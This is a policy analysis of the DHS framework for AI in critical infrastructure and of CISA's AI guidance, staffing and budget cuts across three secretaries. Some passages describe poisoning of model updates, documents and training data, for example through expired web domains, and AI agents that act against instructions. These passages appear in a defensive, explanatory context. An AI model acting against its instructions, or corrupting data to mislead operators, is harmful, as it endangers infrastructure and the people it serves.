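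Once the tool is running, the cloud provider watches for signs of intrusion, and both developers look for unusual behavior and correct the flaws they find. The power company tracks the tool's performance, shares the results, and retests it periodically and after any incident. The companies can warn the rest of the industry through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), which many sectors have for this purpose. Researchers might study whether the tool's errors leave some neighborhoods without power more often than others. If the power goes out, public agencies lead the emergency response.

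The vendor and the power company could easily both fail to test a model after an update. Suppose the model's maker releases a new version that performs better in general but handles one rare sensor fault worse. The vendor installs it and assumes the power company will test it, but the power company tests every six months and does not know that anything has changed. Both have run tests, but nobody has tested the new version on this grid. The April advice to divide responsibilities with vendors would solve the problem if the contract required notice of every update and a test before it took effect. The power company would have to think of that clause and persuade the vendor to agree to it.

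In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describe a comparable hypothetical case at a company that runs transmission lines. An attacker corrupts a model update or a document that an AI assistant consults. The assistant then recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired employee accepts it. The researchers list "unclear vendor-operator responsibility" among the problems that would hamper the response to the incident.

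Their scenario also casts doubt on human approval as a safeguard. ARI cites a review of 74 studies in health care, aviation and the military, which found that people oversee decisions less well after an automated system has given an answer. An engineer who must approve each recommendation therefore adds little protection unless they have the time and independent information to reject it.

### What "voluntary" means

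A company that ignores the Framework breaks no law, and DHS cannot fine it. Companies do not have to tell DHS whether they follow the recommendations, and DHS does not appear to have set up any way to measure how many do. A company that follows them bears the cost and gets no official recognition.

The recommendations can still gain some force indirectly. A power company that copies one into a contract makes it binding on its vendor. Alston & Bird also observed that several of them, such as keeping an incident response plan and vetting suppliers, are already commonly considered part of a reasonable security program. A company that neglected them might have trouble defending itself in court after a failure, though more because of general law than because of the Framework.

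DHS saw a role for law alongside voluntary action, suggesting that public bodies use laws and regulations to advance AI standards, protect fundamental rights and clarify how companies should report incidents. This is in some tension with Mayorkas's argument that wide adoption of the guidance could prevent "precipitous regulation", unless he objected only to hasty rules.

The European Union chose binding rules in its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in running critical infrastructure. Suppliers must meet requirements on risk assessment, traceable results and human oversight before selling such systems. These requirements would apply to a European version of the grid tool if it counted as a safety component.

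Morrison Foerster thought the American document more practical, because companies must work out for themselves what the EU's legal requirements mean in detail. That helps companies that want to act, but the EU's approach has the advantage of also binding companies that don't.

### How Mayorkas's predictions turned out

When Mayorkas released the Framework, he said that it was practical, that it would endure, and that the Board's members would put it into effect. "This is not a document that advances theories," he told reporters, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*.

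Mayorkas was partly right that the guidance was practical. Morrison Foerster agreed that organizations could apply the recommendations immediately, and noted that DHS cited technical resources for many of them, though law firms that sell advice on AI rules benefit when clients take such documents seriously. A manager can check whether the company has vetted its suppliers or added AI to its emergency plans. It is much harder to know whether a developer has made a model that reflects "human values and goals", or whether an operator has built a culture of safety. Baker McKenzie's summary lists 16 tasks for operators without ranking them by urgency. A large utility could divide them among several departments, but a rural water system may have nobody to spare.

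Thapa and colleagues argue that existing AI and security frameworks in general give operators too little help with old equipment, services that cannot stop, and vendor-controlled models. Their criticism of the DHS Framework is narrower. They consider its distinction between attacks using AI and attacks on AI insufficient because it does not capture how a failure spreads. This is only partly fair to DHS, which also had a category for design failures and a level of risk for harm across sectors. Still, naming cross-sector harm does not explain how one faulty model could affect many companies at once.

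Mayorkas predicted that the Framework "will endure," and in a limited sense it has. Baker McKenzie had also expected it to outlast the Board, because industry had done so much to shape it. CISA's *Partner AI Publications* still listed it in October 2025, alongside President Trump's order on American leadership in AI, and the Homeland Security Digital Library still linked to it in April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *DHS roles and responsibilities framework for Artificial Intelligence in critical infrastructure* lists its adoption in 2024 and no later revision or withdrawal.

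DHS intended the Framework to be a "living document" that would change with the industry, according to WaterISAC's notice to water utilities, *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024). Mayorkas wrote in his cover letter that he planned to work with operators to adapt it to particular sectors and to hold talks with other countries. No revised edition or sector version appears to have followed.

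The change of administration probably explains much of this. By mid-March 2025 DHS had closed both the Board and its main forum for confidential talks with infrastructure companies. Officials could still have consulted companies, but not through the most obvious channels. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency issued ten separate practices, also voluntary, for dealing with AI agents that act against instructions.

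The claim about adoption has the least support. Mayorkas said that all 23 Board members supported the Framework and that he expected them to implement it and inspire others to do the same. FedScoop reported that he had already discussed implementation with individual companies. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM and a Board member, called the Framework "a powerful tool" in a statement on IBM's website. A company can offer such praise without changing any product or procedure.

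No Board member or named operator appears to have published an account of implementing the Framework. Some may have used it privately, since they were not required to report it. DHS also built on voluntary commitments that AI companies had already made to the White House, so a developer that tests its models for dangerous capabilities today may be acting on those commitments rather than the Framework. The Board's members lost their seats less than ten weeks after the release, which left Mayorkas's successors without the group he had counted on to lead by example.

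There are few signs that anyone outside the Board has used the Framework. WaterISAC, the water sector's information sharing center, told its members about it within a week, and Thapa and colleagues cited it in 2026. ARI called for new security baselines in an August 2026 report without mentioning the Framework. ARI was mainly concerned with protecting the AI industry itself, including its data centers, so the omission is not strong evidence of neglect.

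Pendleton and colleagues looked more directly at how infrastructure operators use AI, and wrote in December 2026 that "few guardrails have emerged" to ensure that people understand and manage its most acute risks. Their judgment is about the whole field, not the effect of any one document, but it is hard to reconcile with Mayorkas's hope that the Framework would "take hold" across American infrastructure.

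## CISA's work on AI under both secretaries

The usefulness of the Framework and the April 2024 guidelines depended on the help that came with them. A small water company with no AI specialist needs somebody to explain the advice, test its systems and help when a tool malfunctions. In the federal government, much of that work falls to CISA. Under Mayorkas, the agency hired AI staff and rehearsed its response to AI incidents. It lost about a third of its workforce under Noem but continued to publish advice on AI.

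### How a secretary steers CISA

Congress sets CISA's mission by law, so a secretary cannot change it alone. But the agency's director reports to the secretary, who can influence the agency through priorities, staffing, budget requests and the choice of leaders.

The secretary's priorities influence CISA's plans. CISA (2024) stated that its international plan for 2025 and 2026 aligned with "the identified priorities of the Secretary of Homeland Security" and several national strategies. A secretary can affect the agency more bluntly by putting employees on leave, transferring them to other parts of DHS or laying them off, within the limits of employment law. The secretary also defends the department's annual budget request before Congress, which can give CISA more or less than requested.

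The president nominates CISA's director, and the Senate confirms them. A secretary has more say over other senior posts, and those officials matter more when the agency has no confirmed director. CISA had only acting directors under Noem. One of them, Madhu Gottumukkala, had run South Dakota's technology bureau while she was governor. When Nick Andersen joined as head of the cybersecurity division, he thanked both Trump and Noem for their trust in a CISA statement.

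The secretaries share most of these powers with the White House and Congress, so neither deserves all the credit or blame for what happened to the agency.

### Mayorkas: a roadmap, an AI chief and two rehearsals

CISA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* in November 2023, two weeks after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The agency committed to five things: using AI responsibly in its own operations, helping others secure AI systems, protecting infrastructure from malicious uses of AI, cooperating with other agencies and countries, and training or hiring staff who understood the technology.

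The roadmap led to some concrete products. Later that month, CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued guidelines on building AI systems securely. Agencies in more than a dozen other countries endorsed them. CISA also analyzed the sector risk assessments behind the April 2024 guidelines. It ran a pilot project, required by Biden's order, to test whether AI could find security flaws in government software. In July 2024, CISA concluded that AI worked best as a supplement to existing tools, and that some AI tools improved results too little to justify the time analysts spent learning them.

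That conclusion was soon out of date. By July 2026, companies including Anthropic and OpenAI had released systems that could find vulnerabilities at scale, and officials feared that attackers would use them against hospitals, banks and energy networks, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). CISA had been right to build its own expertise, because advice about such a fast-changing technology needs constant revision.

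Lisa Einstein, who had led CISA's AI work as a senior adviser since 2023, became its first chief AI officer in August 2024. CISA created the post to govern its own uses of AI and to help infrastructure operators develop and adopt AI safely. A permanent post can keep such work going when an individual leaves or a director loses interest. But Einstein held it for less than six months under Mayorkas, and most of the projects were already under way, so it is hard to identify results that depended on her promotion.

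CISA ran exercises on AI incidents through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership in which companies and agencies plan for attacks together. In June 2024, more than 50 specialists met at a Microsoft office in Virginia to work through a simulated attack on an AI system. A second exercise, at Scale AI's San Francisco headquarters in September, concerned an AI incident in the financial sector.

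Such exercises are useful because an AI incident can be hard to recognize. If a bank's fraud detector starts approving suspicious payments, an intruder may have corrupted the model, criminals may have found a pattern it misses, or customers' habits may have changed. The bank's security staff, its data scientists and the model's vendor may each know part of the explanation, and an exercise tests whether they know how to reach one another.

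CISA used the lessons to write the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published on 14 January 2025 as a guide to how government, industry and foreign partners could share information about AI threats. The playbook includes checklists of what a company should report about an incident or a newly found flaw, and explains what CISA does with the report and which legal protections cover the company. Reporting is voluntary, and Mayorkas left office six days after the release, so the job of persuading companies to use the playbook passed to the new administration.

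### Noem's case against the agency

At her confirmation hearing on 17 January 2025, Noem told senators that CISA had "gotten far off mission" by working on misinformation and disinformation. According to The Record's *Homeland Security nominee Kristi Noem bashes CISA* (2025), she wanted the agency to be "smaller, more nimble", and to hunt for intruders and help state and local bodies harden their systems. She also called it "incredibly siloed" and wanted it to work more closely with the FBI and the CIA.

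Her argument originated in the 2020 election. CISA had worked with social media companies on false claims about voting, and conservatives accused it of helping to censor them, which CISA denied. Federal News Network described CISA's election security work as a small part of one division. A lawsuit over federal pressure on the platforms reached the Supreme Court, which ruled in June 2024 that the challengers lacked standing to sue, so it did not decide whether the government had broken the law.

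At the San Francisco cybersecurity conference in April 2025, Noem defended the cuts that had already begun. "Instead of just talking about cybersecurity, we're going to do it," she said. Nextgov reported that her staff were reassessing the whole agency and that she estimated the savings from discontinued activities at about $10 million. In February, DHS had put employees who worked to counter disinformation on leave.

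She made her fullest case at a House hearing the following month. She said CISA existed to hunt down hackers and help the small and medium-sized organizations that could not protect themselves, but had spent its time "deciding what was truth, what wasn't truth". She also criticized its competence, saying CISA officials had told her in a briefing that they knew about the Salt Typhoon hack but not how it had happened or how to prevent another, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Secretary Noem Testifies on a Better Path Forward for DHS* (2025).

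An agency that needs the trust of power companies and local officials from both parties has good reason to stay out of arguments about political speech. That justifies ending the misinformation work, which DHS did within weeks, but it does little to justify shrinking the rest of the agency. Noem's complaint about Salt Typhoon is arguably a reason to hire more investigators.

### The cuts in figures

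CISA grew quickly during Mayorkas's four years, to roughly 3,400 employees in January 2025. A year later it had roughly 2,400. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) puts the loss at about a third of the workforce, through both layoffs and departures. The budget figures below also come from McKay, except for the number of positions in the 2027 request, which Cybersecurity Dive reported. Federal fiscal years start in October of the previous calendar year.

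| Budget | Secretary at the time | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | Mayorkas, then Noem | About $2.9 billion | About 3,400 employees in January 2025 |
| Fiscal 2026, as requested | Noem | A cut of $495 million | Nearly a third of positions to go |
| Fiscal 2026, as Congress decided | Noem, then Mullin | A cut of about $300 million | About 2,400 employees in early 2026 |
| Fiscal 2027, as requested | Mullin | About $2.49 billion | 867 positions to go, leaving 2,865 |

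Reports of the latest proposed cut differ widely. CyberScoop (2026) found $707 million in one budget document and $361 million in another, probably because the White House compared the request with different starting points while the 2026 budget was unsettled. McKay's source, the Congressional Research Service, measured a cut of $386 million from the 2025 level.

Many people had already left CISA, and the request for 2,865 positions is higher than the number of employees it had in early 2026, so many of the posts to be abolished were probably empty. This helps explain how Andersen, by then acting director, could promise "hundreds" of new workers in 2026 while the administration sought a smaller agency. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the request would still reduce the number of regional security advisers and slash training support for operators. Those are the services a small utility is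 most likely to notice.

### Did the cuts weaken help to operators?

In a letter to Noem dated 20 October 2025, five House Democrats objected to layoffs in CISA's stakeholder engagement and infrastructure divisions, which work with public and private partners to prevent attacks (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2025). They also cited reports that DHS had reassigned other CISA employees to immigration and border agencies and threatened to fire those who refused to relocate. They asked how DHS had assessed the effect on national cyber defense.

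The members were political opponents of Noem, and three represent Virginia, where CISA has its headquarters and many federal employees live. Their point about the two divisions is still hard to answer, because Noem told Congress in May that CISA should concentrate on smaller operators, and five months later DHS was laying off people whose job was to deal with operators.

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research group that generally favors a hard line on China, told Cybersecurity Dive that losing 30 percent of the staff in an "unstructured drawdown" would hurt every area of CISA's work. When an agency shrinks through resignations and buyouts, employees decide who leaves, and those with the most marketable skills, such as AI specialists, often find other jobs most easily. Neither DHS nor its critics appear to have published how many AI specialists CISA lost.

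James Lewis, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told McKay that many water utilities have about a dozen employees, one of whom "does cybersecurity in his spare time". When CISA withdraws a service, a utility of that size often cannot hire a consultant as a large power company can. It is also poorly placed to judge a vendor's claims about an AI tool.

CISA's leaders disputed accounts of its decline. Gottumukkala complained in September 2025 of "incomplete reporting" about the agency's future, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Leader Prioritizes Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The following January, he told Congress that CISA needed a more technically skilled workforce, "not a larger one". He cited three emergency directives protecting federal networks in 2025, better tools for detecting intruders, and $91.7 million in cybersecurity grants that DHS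 had offered to states and territories. As governor, Noem had been one of only two governors to refuse money from such a program, saying that administering it would enlarge her state government.

These achievements show that CISA still functioned, but most of them involve federal networks or grants rather than direct help to private operators. The clearest evidence about that help came after Noem had left. In late August 2026, under Mullin, CISA stopped offering infrastructure operators six types of free cybersecurity assessment. It called the services redundant, while McKay linked the decision to shortages of staff and money. Both explanations could be true, but operators that had relied on the assessments now had to find replacements. The critics have not identified an attack that a larger CISA would have stopped, so the case for harm rests on lost services and expertise.

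### The AI guidance that continued

CISA's work on AI continued after the change of administration, at least in its publications. In 2025 it published two substantial guides with other agencies, both on problems that the 2024 guidance had treated more generally.

*AI Data Security*, which CISA published in May 2025 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, covers the data that organizations use to train and run AI. An attacker who can alter that data may be able to change the system's behavior without touching its software. The guide gives the example of large collections of web images and text, which are often lists of web addresses. If a listed website's registration lapses, an attacker can buy the domain and replace its contents, and everyone who later downloads the collection gets the altered version.

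The agencies advised organizations to record where data came from and to check it with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. They also recommended digital signatures, encryption and strict limits on access. A hash cannot show whether the data was wrong to begin with, so the agencies also recommended checking data quality before training. The guide covers drift separately. Drift occurs when the real world gradually stops resembling the training data. For example, a water utility that switches from a river to a reservoir may find that its dosing tool has become less accurate, though no one has tampered with it. Operators can address drift by monitoring the tool and retraining it.

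In December 2025 CISA and Australia's cybersecurity agency, with partners in several other countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and switches. The guide has four principles: understand AI and its risks, decide whether a particular use is worthwhile, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

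Its practical advice is stricter than the Framework's. It tells operators to ask vendors where their products contain AI and to seek the ability to turn those features off. It also advises plants, where possible, to send data out to an AI system without giving that system a permanent connection back into their controls. For example, a tool that predicts when a pump will break can work from the pump's readings without being able to operate it. The agencies also warn against relying on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for safety decisions, and advise operators to keep the manual skills they would need if the AI failed.

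This partly solves the grid operator's problem of a vendor changing a model without notice, because it tells the buyer what to demand. But it is voluntary, and small buyers would need help from CISA's remaining advisers to apply it.

Seven weeks later, the agency described its priorities to Congress without mentioning AI. Gottumukkala (2026), in *Oversight of the Department of Homeland Security*, written testimony dated 21 January, listed federal networks, physical threats, state and local support, incident reporting and preparations for the football World Cup. The omission suggests that AI was not among the achievements CISA's leaders most wanted Congress to notice, but not that the agency had abandoned the subject, since it had just published its guide to AI in industrial systems. Gottumukkala did support renewing the 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber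 threats, and the AI playbook depends on that law.

### What the AI Action Plan asked of DHS

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration recommended that DHS set up an information sharing and analysis center for AI, or AI-ISAC, and issue guidance to companies on AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats. It also encouraged CISA to add AI to its playbooks for responding to cyber incidents, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

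Most existing ISACs serve a single sector. If a bank discovers that attackers can manipulate a widely used AI model, its ISAC can warn other banks, but a hospital using the same model may not hear in time. An AI-ISAC could warn every sector at once. The IT-ISAC, which serves technology companies, welcomed the attention to information sharing but argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using existing centers. It had an interest in the outcome, since a new center might compete with it, but existing centers already have members who trust them.

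Progress on the AI-ISAC was slow. At an event on 3 February 2026, six months after the plan and a month before Trump announced Noem's replacement, Andersen described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and said he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that he also said the administration wanted to "get that relationship right". The center does not appear to have opened by early December 2026.

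Other departments have taken on part of its purpose. In June 2026 Trump ordered the Treasury, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and the White House cyber director to bring together AI developers and essential services to share information about vulnerabilities found by AI. The group began work in July and includes developers of open-source models, who had little representation on Mayorkas's Board. Claims Journal's report did not list DHS among the agencies responsible.

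DHS has come closer to delivering the guidance. CISA's December 2025 guide covers AI risks in industrial systems. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that CISA joined two other agencies in October 2026 in advising AI developers on how to test their models securely. The plan recommended something closer to a general guide for companies on finding and fixing flaws in AI systems, and neither of these is one. There is also no clear sign that CISA has updated its incident playbooks for AI.

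### CISA under Mullin

Mullin told Congress in 2026 that he planned to rebuild parts of CISA, according to GovCIO's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*. On 26 October, CISA published a ten-page strategy, *CISA 2030*, in which it promised to lead national analysis of how to secure new technologies, including "superintelligence", the administration's preferred term for advanced AI. Geller (2026) noted in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* that the strategy otherwise discussed AI only briefly. CISA gave itself 60 days to begin reviewing its services, so there were few results to judge by early December.

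The White House has given CISA no visible role in its new AI task force. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed a much larger role for CISA in August, when it called for the government to make AI a critical infrastructure sector and have CISA lead its cybersecurity. Supporters cite CISA's experience across sectors. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, predicted a turf war over who would lead the sector, according to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026). Andersen has resisted treating AI itself as critical infrastructure. He thinks data centers and communications networks are probably critical but sees AI as something they produce, according to GovCIO's *CISA is Evolving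 How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*.

Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, as CISA's director. LoSapio avoided questions about the agency's budget, staffing and priorities at his Senate hearing on 19 November, Geller (2026) reported in *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*.
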